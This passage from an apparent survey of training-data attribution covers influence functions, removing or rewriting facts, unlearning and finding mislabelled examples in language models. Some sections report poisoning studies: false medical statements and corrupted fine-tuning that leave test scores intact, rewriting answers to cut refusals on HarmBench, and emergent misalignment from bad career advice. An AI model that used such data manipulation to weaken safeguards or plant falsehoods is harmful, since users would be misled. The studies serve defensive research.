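- **A shared name.** The model correctly completed "Alemayehu Shumye died in the city of" with Addis Ababa. The top passage was about another man called Alemayehu, a professor in California who writes about human rights in Ethiopia. The model may have guessed the city from the name.
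- **The same relation.** For the prompt that asks whom Disneyland is named after, the top passage said that Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw.
- **A step of reasoning.** For a man whose native language was Dutch, the top passage said that he was born in Amsterdam.
- **No visible connection.** For the city where Cadillac was formed, the top passage advertised a podcast about comics.

The first three could plausibly help a model predict the answer. The podcast looks like an error. Chang and colleagues suspect that long or repetitive passages sometimes score highly because many slightly relevant tokens add up.

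The share of supporting passages fell again for the most common facts, those with at least 10,000 passages naming both entities. Saturation may be part of the reason, because the model learns such facts early and their gradients are small by the end of training. Some of the prompts were also meaningless, such as a question about which country "City" is in.

Chang and colleagues also looked at 1,592 prompts that the model got wrong, and searched for the passages that most influenced each wrong answer. For 28.5% of these answers, at least one of the top ten passages stated the answer the model gave. Many of these answers were not really mistakes. The answer key listed Ricky Gervais as a comedian and the model said "actor", but he is both. For Victoria Park, the key said Australia and the model said the United Kingdom, but both countries have one.

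Far more of the passages behind wrong answers matched only part of the prompt or the answer. When asked for the language of the word "Présent", the model answered "English". One of the most influential passages repeated a website notice that an entry was available only in certain languages, which nearly always included English. The notice may well have been true. A model can guess wrong from accurate text, so an engineer who looks for a false page behind every wrong answer will often find none.

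### Retraining without the relevant sentences

Sindlinger and colleagues, whose grammar tests appeared in the previous section, also deleted the text relevant to certain facts and retrained. They used one model trained on 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text and another on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They tested each fact with a multiple-choice question, such as which country Warsaw is the capital of. A fact counted as learned only if the model ranked the right option first for all three wordings of the question. They tested only facts whose two entities appeared together at least ten times in the training text.

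For each of these facts that a model had learned, they deleted every sentence that named both entities. If an entity had fewer than 30,000 mentions, they also deleted the sentences that named only that entity. Then they trained a second model on what was left.

| Training text | Facts tested | Accuracy before | Change after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly licensed text | 601 | 18.8% | −3.7 points |
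| Wikipedia | 3,221 | 20.5% | −3.2 points |

Deleting grammatical patterns had a much larger effect. In the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens, accuracy fell by 32 points for words such as "anymore", which usually need a negation, and by 14.2 points for a word-order pattern in questions.

The small net change for facts combines larger gains and losses. The first Wikipedia model got about 660 of the 3,221 facts right, and the second got 261 of those wrong, or about 40%. Since accuracy fell by only 3.2 points, the second model must have got about 160 facts right that the first got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that deleting an entity also removes a likely wrong answer to other questions. For example, with few mentions of Warsaw left, the model can correctly choose Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic.

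Chance probably explains some of the gains and losses too, because the researchers trained each model once and the two models saw their data in different orders. The drop of 3.2 points may therefore understate how much the deleted sentences mattered, and the 261 lost facts probably overstate it.

The researchers then took the facts that only the first model knew and asked which sentences most influenced them. In the openly licensed text, at most 35% of the top-ten sentences named both entities in the fact, and in Wikipedia at most 26% did. These figures are only a proxy for support, because a sentence can name Paris and France without saying that Paris is the capital. With K-FAC on Wikipedia, 19% of the top-ten sentences named both entities and 66% named only one. A few others expressed the right relation for the wrong entity, such as the capital of Germany.

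The 66% are not necessarily errors. The researchers also deleted many sentences that mention only one of the entities, so their retraining can't show whether the second model failed because it lacked those sentences or because it lacked sentences that mention both.

### Repeated facts and misleading lookalikes

Web text about one fact differs from web text about another in many ways at once, so it is hard to see why an influence method fails. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore built training sets in which they could change one property at a time. They fine-tuned the 4-billion-weight model Qwen3.5-4B on documents about 50 invented functions, each of which always returns one invented value. The model could have learned which value belongs to which function only from these documents.

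The number of documents per function, N, ranged from 1 to 50. The documents for one function all stated the same fact in different styles, such as a tutorial or a cheat sheet. The score, recall, is the share of a function's N documents that appear among the N highest-ranked documents.

In another version, they added one distractor for every real document. Each distractor copied the wording of the test question and ended in the right value, but was about a different function. If the question was about the output of f2 and the answer was v2, the distractor gave v2 as the output of g2.

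| Method | Recall, 1 document per fact | Recall, 50 documents per fact | Average recall | Average recall with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.06 |
| TRAK | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| TrackStar | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

Keyword search had an advantage here because each function has a unique name. But the influence methods had access to the same names and still missed most of the documents.

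Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to the loss. If the model gives a token the probability p, the usual loss is −log p. They compared it with the negative log-odds, −log(p/(1 − p)), and showed that the gradients are related by

gradient of the usual loss = (1 − p) × gradient of the negative log-odds

When p is 0.99, the usual gradient is a hundredth of the other one. After training, the tokens that state a well-learned fact are often those the model predicts most confidently, so they contribute almost nothing to the document's score. This is a token-level version of saturation. Averaging over the whole document then dilutes the effect of the few tokens that matter.

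Switching to the negative log-odds and scoring each document by its ten highest-scoring tokens raised EK-FAC's average recall from 0.59 to 1.00 without distractors and from 0.06 to 1.00 with them. TrackStar's recall rose to 0.96 without distractors, but only to 0.13 with them. On a harder task, where the model had to learn rules for sorting luggage and other objects, the best influence method reached 0.55 and keyword search reached 1.00.

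This shows that the gradients contained information about which documents state the fact, and the standard methods lost it. It doesn't show that the new scores are better estimates of what removing a document would do. With 50 documents stating the same fact, accurate leave-one-out estimates could all be close to zero. The distractors may also have had real influence, since they showed the model how to complete a sentence worded exactly like the question. Recall only measures whether a method finds documents that state the fact, so testing whether its scores predict the effect of removing a document requires actually removing documents.

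### Poor estimates or real dependence

Yu and colleagues also ran a removal test, using the Wikipedia facts from Akyürek and colleagues and a version of mT5 with 300 million weights. They chose 50 facts that the model had learned during fine-tuning. Of about 1.56 million training examples, 11,522 stated one of these facts. They removed either those examples or the same number of examples chosen by some other method, then fine-tuned the model again from its original state. They ran most conditions with eight random seeds, but those in the first two rows below with three. With nothing removed, the model answered 86% of the 50 questions correctly on average.

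| Examples removed | Average share of each fact's supporting examples removed | Drop on the 50 facts | Drop on other facts with the same relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All those that state the facts | 100% | 9 points | 1.1 points |
| Chosen by keyword search | 76% | 15 points | 2.4 points |
| Chosen by TRAK | 13% | 8 points | 4.2 points |
| Chosen by TRAK with the new loss | 24% | 40 points | 11.7 points |
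| Chosen by EK-FAC | 17% | 30 points | 10.9 points |
| Chosen by EK-FAC with the new loss and top ten tokens | 28% | 46 points | 13.9 points |

Deleting every example that stated the facts lowered the model's score by 9 points, with a standard error of 3. Deleting the examples selected with EK-FAC lowered it by up to 46 points, although this left most of the supporting examples in place. Poor estimates can't explain the difference, because both drops were measured after retraining. The difference also confirms what Park and colleagues found with TRAK three years earlier.

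The last column shows that removing the influential examples also made the model worse at other facts with the same relations, such as other people's birthplaces, but barely affected facts with different relations. Some of these examples apparently taught the model what kind of answer a question needs.

The experiment shows that the other fine-tuning examples mattered more than those stating the facts, but not that a model can learn an arbitrary fact that no document stated. mT5's original training included Wikipedia, so it may have retained some trace of each fact, and the fine-tuning examples may then have taught it mainly how to express what it had already learned. In the experiment with invented functions, a model could have got an unstated fact right only by luck.

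The same table also suggests that the estimates were poor. Changing the loss raised the drop for TRAK from 8 points to 40, so the original version had missed most of the examples that mattered. The better rankings contained more supporting examples, 24% instead of 13%. Better estimates therefore narrowed the gap between influence and support in this test, but most of the supporting examples still didn't make the list.

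The question is more open for large models trained from scratch, because Chang and colleagues' results come from extra training steps and Sindlinger and colleagues' models were small. Sindlinger and colleagues report that Ruis and colleagues (2025) used EK-FAC on models with 7 and 35 billion weights and found supporting documents among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. The same gap therefore appears at a larger scale. This result doesn't explain the gap, but redundancy could account for some of it.

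An engineer looking for pages that say "30 days" should start with a keyword search. If she wants to know which pages make the assistant say it, an influence method may find pages that a search would miss, such as those about other shops' returns.

### Supporting documents that are false

Finding a document that states the answer doesn't show that the answer is correct. Chang and colleagues used a second model to judge whether a passage stated the fact, not whether the passage was right. Akyürek and colleagues warn that their benchmark includes Wikipedia text that nobody had checked for accuracy, and that people should not use it as a source of information. A method that found a false sentence in that text would still be scored as correct.

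Accurate documents can also give misleading support. The top passage for the Victoria Park answer accurately described a park in east London and supports "United Kingdom", but the answer key refers to a different park.

*OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that searches trillions of training tokens in real time to show which parts of a reply from one of the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models appear word for word in the training data. One suggested use is fact checking, where the tool can help by leading the user to a source she can assess. But a match shows only that a document supports the reply, not that it influenced it. If twenty websites had copied the shop's old policy, the tool could show the engineer all twenty outdated copies.

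## Adding, deleting and rewriting facts in training data

Once the engineer has found the web pages that say "30 days", she can delete or rewrite them, retrain the model, and see whether its answer changes. Researchers who ran experiments like this on chosen facts found that deleting documents about a fact makes a model less likely to learn it, but the model often learns it anyway. Adding or rewriting text can change a model's answers much more, whether or not the new text is true.

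Most of these experiments vary only whether a fact is present in the training data. To find out whether its truth matters, researchers have to train models on true and false versions of the same material and know beforehand which is which.

### Removing documents about a fact

In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) tested what happens if documents about a fact are removed just before a model learns it. They used two OLMo 2 models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. They looked for facts that a model first got right at one saved point in training and kept getting right for thousands of steps. They then went back to the previous saved point, replaced the documents that named both halves of a fact, such as "Paris" and "France", and repeated that stretch of training. The replacements were unrelated documents from the next stretch. Nearly all had exactly as many tokens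 as the originals, so the rest of the data stayed in place.

Accuracy on the chosen facts fell, but it stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the score from always guessing the most common answer. The models failed to learn the facts only when the researchers replaced every document that named either half of a fact, which was 17% to 44% of the documents in that stretch of the training data. Accuracy on other facts barely changed, so the replacements had not made the models worse in general.

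Exam questions often have no pair of names to search for, so the researchers used keyword search to pick 1,000 documents to replace for each question. On a set of science questions, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 90% to 48%, compared with 25% for guessing. But the search was imprecise. GPT-5 judged samples of the matched documents, and only 10% to 61% were judged to contain enough information to answer the question, depending on the questions and the search method.

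The starting figure is 90% rather than 100% because such experiments are noisy. The researchers had chosen questions that the model answered correctly the first time, so an exact repeat would have scored 100%. When they repeated the training from the same weights with the same documents in the same order, the model got a tenth of the questions wrong. They attribute this to how the work is divided among processors, and they ran every condition three to five times to allow for it.

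In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) removed facts from a whole stage of training. They took an English model with 572 million weights, trained it further on about 60 billion tokens of Persian text, and then tested it in Persian on 500 true facts, each with one correct option and four plausible wrong ones.

| Change to the Persian text | Share of text removed | Accuracy in Persian |
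|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 46.6% |
| Removed sentences that name both the subject and the object | 0.61% | 40.0% |
| Removed every sentence that names the subject | 8.50% | 32.4% |
| Replaced those sentences with neutral ones about the subject | 8.09% | 28.0% |
| Removed random sentences that name no subject or object | 7.79% | 47.2% |
| No Persian training at all | – | 26.0% |

The random removal controls for the possibility that the drop from 46.6% to 32.4% came from training on less Persian. Removing a similar amount of unrelated text made no clear difference, so the missing sentences about the subjects must explain most of the drop.

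In both experiments, the researchers changed how much text mentioned certain facts, but the facts were true throughout. The results would probably be similar for a popular misconception that appeared in as many documents.

### Why deleting one document rarely deletes a fact

The simplest reason is redundancy, as with the two copies of the refund line. But these experiments removed far more than one copy, and the models still learned many of the facts.

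A fact can be spread over several sentences. One may name Albert Einstein and the next may say that he died in Princeton, so a search for sentences containing both names misses the fact. Oji and colleagues think this is why removing only the sentences with both names was not enough. Their model still chose the right answer in Persian for 30.1% of the facts it got wrong in English, so it probably hadn't carried them over from English. After they removed every sentence about the subjects of the facts, the share fell to 24.4%, about the same as for the model with no Persian training.

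The model may also have learned the fact from other text. After Oji and colleagues removed every Persian sentence about the subjects, accuracy was 39.9% on facts that the model answered correctly in English and 24.4% on the rest. Some knowledge had apparently transferred between languages, although not much. Nadkarni and colleagues suggest that their models could have used documents from earlier in training, or linked two names through a chain of documents, none of which mentions both.

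Finally, a model can guess. A Persian name makes an Iranian birthplace likely, even for a model trained on no text about the person. When Oji and colleagues replaced the plausible wrong options with randomly chosen ones, accuracy after the full removal rose from 32.4% to 42.4%.

Deleting a passage from the training data doesn't always stop a model from completing it word for word. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers took passages a model could complete exactly, removed all training text that shared a run of words with them, and trained a new model from scratch. The new model could still complete some of them exactly. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, similarly found that habits such as bold formatting often changed little after they filtered out the training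 examples that showed them.

### Inserting one text

In *How New Data Permeates LLM Knowledge and How to Dilute It*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) added texts instead of removing them. They wrote 1,320 short texts with the help of a language model, each ending in one of 12 keywords, such as "vermilion", "haggis" or "electrician". One text describes hurricanes as popular gathering places and ends by associating joy with the colour vermilion. They inserted one text at a time into a model's training, replacing one of the eight examples in each batch with the same text for 20 to 40 batches in a row.

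Afterwards, the model sometimes gave vermilion as the colour of sand, polluted water or human skin. Sun and colleagues call this priming and measure it by how much more likely the keyword becomes after prompts on the same theme:

priming score = average over prompts of (probability of the keyword after training ÷ probability before)

If the probability of "vermilion" after "The color of sand typically is" rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100. The model would still give that answer only once in a hundred tries, so a high ratio doesn't always mean users would notice.

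The researchers looked for a way to predict the score before training. They tried eight measures, including the text's length and the model's overall loss on it. The best predictor was the probability that the model already gave to the keyword at the end of the text. The keyword tended to spread to other prompts when this probability was below about 1 in 1,000, and spread little when it was higher. The pattern held for three families of models. It was visible after the model had been trained on a text only three times, at intervals of 20 batches.

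To test whether surprise causes the spread, Sun and colleagues rewrote 48 of the worst texts, adding intermediate explanations that made the keyword less surprising. The median priming score fell by 75% in PaLM 2 and by 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original text. Because the texts were chosen for their unusually high scores, some might have scored lower on a second attempt anyway. But this way of expanding the texts reduced the spread more than the other two ways they tried, which makes their explanation more convincing, although they still don't know the mechanism.

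The texts ranged from simple true statements, through exaggerations and factual errors, to scrambled words, but the predictor measures how much a text surprises the model. An obscure true fact can surprise the model more than a common myth, and would then spread further. An engineer who sees "vermilion" turning up everywhere can suspect that the model recently learned something unexpected, but can't conclude that it was false.

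### Training on true and false versions

*Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) compared models trained on false statements with models trained on matched true ones. Part of the test was a game called Guess the Capital, in which a fixed procedure turns a model's factual answers into a choice of card. When asked directly, the eight models trained on false statements gave the false answer at least 95.8% of the time. In the game, they chose the false answer only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than the models trained on true statements.

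The same false text therefore appears to have an overwhelming influence on one measure and a modest influence on the other. Direct questions can also miss an effect. For some facts, the models still answered correctly, but their choices in the game shifted towards the false answer.

Tian and Rizoiu also used Facebook posts that exaggerated the number of arson arrests during the 2019–20 Australian bushfires. They varied the number and the wording separately. Misleading wording led models to assert that people had been arrested for arson even when the training text gave the number as 24 instead of the inflated figure. Correcting only the number in such a record would leave the misleading wording, its more persistent error, in place.

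Overall test scores are a poor way to detect false records, as studies of medical falsehoods show. Alber and colleagues reported in 2025 that false medical statements in the training data changed a model's answers while its scores on standard medical tests stayed about the same. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* describes a similar pattern in versions of GPT-4o trained on clean or deliberately corrupted examples. On one set of medical exam questions, the model trained with corrupted vaccine examples scored 78.9%, compared with 81.9% for the model trained on clean ones. For drug examples, the scores were 80.2% with corrupted data and 80.8% with clean data.

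On a test based on research abstracts, the corrupted drug examples did lower accuracy, from 67.7% to 61.2%, a drop of about three times the standard error of the difference. But a developer couldn't tell from even a drop of that size which examples were false, and training on many accurate but narrow examples could cause a similar drop.

In all these comparisons, someone had labelled the text as true or false before training. The models' behaviour is a poor substitute for such labels. In Krestnikov's tests, models stopped favouring correct mathematics once they could learn the pattern in the errors.

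### Deleting and rewriting the same examples

An experimenter who rewrites a record removes its old content and adds new content at the same time. In terms of the influence formula from earlier, if z is the original example and z′ is the rewritten one, then for a small change

estimated rise in the loss on q = (1/n) × g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ [g(z) − g(z′)]

The first gradient gives the effect of deleting the original, and the second gives the effect of adding the replacement. The total effect can be large even when the original had no influence.

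Suppose ten web pages give the refund window as 30 days, and a model gives each answer in proportion to the number of pages that state it. Deleting one page doesn't change the model's answers, because the other nine still give 30 days. Rewriting that page to give 45 days makes the model answer "45 days" a tenth of the time. The rewrite shows that the page's content can affect the model's answers, but not that the original answer of 30 days depended on that page.

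Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, compared these interventions on the same examples. They used influence functions to pick the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples that most encouraged or discouraged a behaviour. They then deleted those examples, counted them twice, or kept the questions and rewrote the answers. Each time, they retrained from the same starting model with the data in the same order.

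The researchers' main test was whether four models would decline to answer questions that have no known answer. Deleting examples or counting them twice had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to those predicted. Rewriting examples could raise or lower how often models declined. The 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 model originally declined 47% of the unanswerable questions. This rose to 60% when the researchers rewrote the answers in the most encouraging examples as refusals, and to 50% when they rewrote random examples.

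They repeated the comparison on refusals of harmful requests. The table shows the model's score on HarmBench, a set of such requests, where a higher score means a safer model. The original score was 0.841.

| Change to 2.5% of the examples | Examples that most encouraged refusal | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Counted twice | 0.816 | 0.853 |
| Rewritten to encourage refusal | 0.859 | 0.844 |
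| Rewritten to discourage refusal | 0.416 | 0.631 |

Deleting the examples that most *discouraged* refusal also gave 0.825, although the influence scores predicted the opposite effect. But rewriting the selected examples to discourage refusal did twice as much damage as rewriting random ones. Luo and colleagues conclude that influence scores can be useful for choosing where to intervene even when deletion has little effect. This seems right for the behaviours they tested, but they changed thousands of answers, or at least a fixed share of the data, at once, so the experiment can't show what rewriting one example would do.

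It also shows little about truth. Declining to answer may be right or wrong, depending on the question, and Luo and colleagues chose the new answers for the behaviour they encouraged. The same applies to another test, in which Nadkarni and colleagues swapped male and female pronouns in documents that mentioned stereotyped professions. The swap reduced gender bias in both of their models, but it must also have made some true sentences about real people false.

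Replacing a deleted record with neutral text about the same subject may also introduce an effect of its own. In the Persian experiment, accuracy was 28.0% with neutral sentences about the subjects and 32.4% with no sentences about them. Oji and colleagues suggest that the repetitive new sentences weakened what the model had learned in English, or that duplicated text made the model worse. They trained only one model per condition, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

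### A statement that stays likely after the answers stop

Whether a model has lost a fact depends on how the experimenter measures it. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model twenty invented facts, one after another. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. After each fact, they tested the model with new questions, some of which required it to apply the fact, for example by inferring that a Zorvathine container would melt if filled with liquid nitrogen.

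In one version of the experiment, the model trained repeatedly on a single statement of each fact. In the other, it trained on 24 varied examples for each fact, such as rewordings and questions with answers. After training on the twentieth fact, it correctly answered 1% of the questions about the earlier facts in the first version and 46% in the second.

A follow-up showed that this difference came mainly from how the model learned the later facts. The researchers taught it one fact and then ten others. It later answered about 8% of the questions about the first fact if they had taught the ten with repeated statements, and about 46% if they had used varied examples. How the model had learned the first fact made no clear difference. The apparent effect of one training example can therefore depend heavily on the form of the examples that follow it.

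O'Neill and colleagues also tracked the log-probability of a standard sentence for each fact. In 54 cases, the model had learned a fact from repeated statements but now failed every question about it. The median case kept 69% of the original gain in log-probability. If training had raised the sentence's log-probability by 10 nats, 6.9 would remain, making the sentence about 1,000 times as likely as before training but about 1/22 as likely as just after the model learned the fact.

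Measuring only the model's answers would suggest that the training had left no trace, while measuring log-probability would suggest that most of its effect survived. The wrong answers suggest a reason for the difference, since in 225 of the 327 the model gave content from a fact it had learned later.

It is less clear that the old fact was still stored in a usable form. The researchers measured one sentence per fact, and they acknowledge that they did not show anyone could recover the lost answers. Some of the remaining gain could come from the later training, because learning one short invented statement may lead the model to give similar ones a higher probability. Measuring sentences that the model never trained on would show the size of this effect. Even with varied examples, the training also lowered the average score on 100 ordinary tasks from 81% to 62%.

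The facts were invented, and most contradicted what the model had already learned. The experiment shows that a model can still assign high probability to a false statement long after being trained on it, but the experiment included no true statements for comparison.

### Untraining and unlearning

When people ask a developer to make a model "unlearn" something, they may want either of two results. Triantafillou and colleagues propose separate names for them. Let D be the training data and S the examples that someone wants gone:

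- **Untraining** aims for the model that would have resulted from training on D without S.
- **Unlearning** aims for the model that would have resulted from training on D without any example of the knowledge or behaviour that S represents.

An example with shapes illustrates the difference between untraining and unlearning. A model has learned to recognise a set of shapes, and someone asks the developer to remove two circles and a star. The remaining data contains several other circles but few other stars. After untraining, the model still recognises the two circles, because it learned about circles from the remaining data, but it no longer recognises the star. After unlearning, it recognises neither circles nor stars.

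Deleting one training example and retraining is untraining by definition, so the deletion hasn't failed if the model can still produce the fact from other examples. But it would be wrong to tell a customer that the model can no longer produce a fact just because the developer has deleted one page containing it.

The engineer often wants unlearning but has only enough information for untraining. If twenty pages repeat the old refund policy and she finds twelve, removing their influence leaves the influence of the other eight. Triantafillou and colleagues cite research in which untraining methods failed badly when researchers had found only some of the corrupted examples.

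The full set of examples for a fact can also be hard to identify. Nadkarni and colleagues had to replace every document that named either half of a fact before their models stopped learning it, and most of those documents presumably didn't state the fact. If unlearning "30 days" means removing everything that could lead a model to that answer, the set may include accurate pages about other shops. Triantafillou and colleagues accept that a few examples don't uniquely define the knowledge to remove, and their definition excludes general abilities with no clear set of examples.

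Neither procedure requires the removed information to be false. Developers use untraining to remove mislabelled or outdated examples, and also to delete accurate private data when a person asks. They try to make models unlearn instructions for building weapons, which are dangerous because they might work. If the engineer makes the assistant unlearn "30 days", that doesn't teach it that the shop's refund window is 14 days, which has to come from another record.

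## Using influence scores to find wrong or harmful training examples

An engineer who can't check all of her million training examples can use influence scores to help decide which to check first. If most of the examples are right and she has a small set of questions with answers she trusts, an example that makes the model worse at those questions is more likely than average to be wrong. In one experiment with handwritten digits, checking the highest-scoring examples first found about four times as many errors as checking at random. But the method also flags many accurate examples, and some kinds of error hardly affect the scores.

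### Two scores for suspicion

The first score is an example's influence on the loss over a trusted set of questions. *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima* (2025) states the assumption behind it, that correctly labelled examples lower this loss and mislabelled ones raise it.

The second score, self-influence, needs no trusted set. It is the influence formula with the training example as its own query:

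self-influence of z = (1/n) × g(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

An example's influence score on itself estimates how much worse the model would predict that example if it had not trained on it. A correct example usually has others like it, so the model could predict it anyway. A wrong label, such as "chair" on a photograph of a cat, conflicts with the rest of the data, so the model can learn it only from that example. This reasoning fails if the rest of the data is wrong too.

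A simpler method than ranking examples by self-influence is to check those with the highest loss, but the two can give different results. In the delivery example from the section on why influence does not show truth, the fitted line missed all four delivery times by 0.75 hours, so they have the same loss. But the formula gives the three-crate delivery a self-influence of 0.42 and each one-crate delivery 0.05, because the large delivery pulls the line towards itself. Self-influence combines how badly an example fits with how unusual it is. The six hours recorded for the large delivery may still be right despite its higher score.

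### Early tests with flipped labels

In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), Koh and Liang tested self-influence on a spam filter trained on 4,147 emails. They flipped the labels of a random 10%, then simulated a reviewer who works down a ranked list and corrects any flipped label. Across 40 repetitions, ranking by self-influence found the flipped labels with fewer checks than ranking by loss or checking at random. *Interpreting Black Box Predictions using Fisher Kernels* (2018) improved on this result by using a small, correctly labelled set of emails from the same collection.

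Bae and colleagues ran a similar test on handwritten digits, in which 10% of the examples had random labels. The 20% of examples with the highest self-influence included over 80% of the mislabelled ones. About 40% of the examples in that group were therefore mislabelled, compared with 10% in a random sample.

Ghorbani and Zou used Shapley values, which average a record's contribution over many subsets of the data. They measured each example's contribution to accuracy on a separate set of 1,000 examples, and then inspected the least valuable ones first. They tried this on three training sets:

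- 3,000 emails, 600 of them with flipped labels;
- 1,000 photographs of flowers, 100 of them mislabelled;
- 1,000 pictures of clothes, 100 of them mislabelled.

Shapley values needed the fewest inspections in all three. The leave-one-out effect worked reasonably well for the flowers but was about as good as random inspection for the other two, probably because removing one example in a thousand rarely changes a model's accuracy, so most of the differences are zero or noise. Even actually removing single records can therefore be a poor way to find errors.

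Influence scores that find wrong labels in simple data don't always work as well on harder data. In *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026), one score threshold flagged almost 90% of the flipped labels on handwritten digits and only 0.40% of the correct ones. On chest X-rays, the scores separated flipped from correct labels less clearly, because correctly labelled images had higher scores too.

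### Tests on language models

Some of the best results come from data on human preferences. Developers show people two replies, ask which is better, and train a reward model to predict the choice. The reward model's scores then guide the assistant's training. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) used a reward model with 8 billion weights to look for bad labels in such data.

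They first flipped some of the 15,000 labels to favour longer replies (6.56% of labels) or flattering ones (4.17%). To find the labels that favoured length, they used 2,629 trusted comparisons in which the better reply was short. To find those that favoured flattery, they used 171 in which the better reply was helpful and free of flattery. Influence scores detected both kinds of flipped label better than GPT-4o and several outlier-detection methods.

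They then applied the method to the original labels. Human reviewers judged 47 of 100 flagged examples to be mislabelled, so more than half of the flagged labels were acceptable.

Other tests went less well:

- **Wrong labels in classification tasks.** In *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025), 20% of the labels were wrong, and the researchers removed the 30% of examples that looked most suspicious. For Llama 3.2 1B, influence methods did poorly compared with removing 30% at random, although they did better with two other models.
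- **Toxic text.** *IF-GUIDE* (2025) removed up to 10% of a small model's training data, choosing the examples with the most influence on toxic replies. After retraining, toxicity fell by at most 10%.
- **Unsafe examples among similar safe ones.** In *DATE-LM* (2025), methods became substantially worse at finding unsafe training examples when the data also contained safe examples that resembled them.

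The first result is a particular problem in practice. The researchers could see that the method was failing with one of the models because they knew which labels were wrong. An engineer who didn't know this would still get a ranked list, with nothing to indicate that it was no better than chance.

### How the share of errors changes the result

These experiments often plant errors in 10% or 20% of the examples. If errors are rarer, a larger share of the flagged examples will be error-free, even if the method is just as good at telling examples with errors from those without.

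Suppose a method flags 90% of wrong examples and 5% of correct ones. In a training set of 10,000 examples, the results would be:

| Share of examples that are wrong | Wrong examples flagged | Correct examples flagged | Share of flagged examples that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,800 | 400 | 82% |
| 5% | 450 | 475 | 49% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 500 | 2% |

With the much lower false-alarm rate of 0.40% from the handwritten digits, the last figure would be 18%. To calculate her own figure, the engineer needs to know roughly how many of her examples are wrong. She can't get that number from the influence scores, but she could estimate it by checking a random sample.

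### Rare examples that are correct

Suppose one training page correctly gives a 3-day refund window for made-to-measure shoes, and another gives 3 days for ordinary boots because of a typing error. No other page contains either claim. The model can learn each claim only from its own page, so both pages have high self-influence.

Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that this situation is common. Many datasets have a long tail of rare cases, each with only one or two examples. During training, nothing distinguishes the only example of a rare case from a mistake. To do well on rare cases, a model therefore has to memorize such examples, and it memorizes mistakes along with them.

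Feldman and Zhang tested this theory in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020). They trained thousands of image classifiers on random subsets of the data and estimated each image's memorization score, which measures how much training on an image changes the model's prediction for that image. The high-scoring images were a mix of mislabelled, ambiguous and merely unusual examples.

In ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, about 32% of the training images had a memorization score of 0.3 or more. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by 2.6. If most of the memorized images had been mistakes, removing them should have lowered accuracy less than removing random ones did, or even raised it.

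Of the 50,000 small training photographs in CIFAR-100, 18,099 scored above 0.25. Even if 5% of all the labels were wrong and every mislabelled photograph scored that high, about 86% of the 18,099 would have correct labels.

Feldman and Zhang also looked for memorized CIFAR-100 images that greatly helped models recognise a particular test image. They found 888 such test images, 774 of which depended on a single training image. Removing the helpful training images lowered accuracy on those test images from 72.1% to 45.4%. The pairs with the strongest influence were nearly all near-duplicates or photographs taken together, but most pairs were unusual images that looked alike. An engineer who deletes everything with high self-influence will lose many helpful examples like these.

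A trusted test set partly solves this problem. Training on a correct page about made-to-measure shoes should lower the loss on a question about them, but the test set can only show this if it includes such a question.

Accurate examples can also raise the loss on a test set. Koh and Liang used hospital records to predict which patients would be readmitted. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had been readmitted. They removed 20 of the 21 who had not been, so that three of the remaining four children had been readmitted. The model then made mistakes about many children in the test set. For one of these mistakes, the four children's records were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other record. The three readmitted children's records pushed the model towards the mistake because the 20 other records were missing, not because anyone had altered them.

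### Errors that the scores miss

Randomly flipped labels are easier to find than many real mistakes, because each one conflicts with the examples around it. If twenty websites repeat a shop's old refund policy, the model can predict each page from the other nineteen. Each of those pages then has low self-influence, and a single page with the new policy looks more suspicious.

Comparing with a trusted answer of "14 days" may not reveal the old pages either, because removing any one copy can have almost no effect.

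*A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* (Myrtakis, 2025) compared several influence-based scores on images and tables of data. Self-influence was effective at finding mislabelled examples, but none of the scores could find anomalous examples, whose fault doesn't lie in the label.

### Bad advice with unequal effects

Developers may also want to find the examples that make a model behave badly, which can differ from the examples that are wrong. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on harmful material about one subject starts giving harmful answers about others.

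They trained OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, then asked it 44 questions, mostly unrelated to careers, ten times each. They used another language model to judge the answers and found about 45% misaligned. They estimated each training example's influence on these answers, removed a fifth of the examples, and retrained. They repeated each condition with 12 combinations of starting weights and data order.

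| Examples removed (20%) | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Random | about 45% |
| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

WildGuard is a model that classifies text as harmful or safe. Removing examples according to their loss or length had little or no predictable effect.

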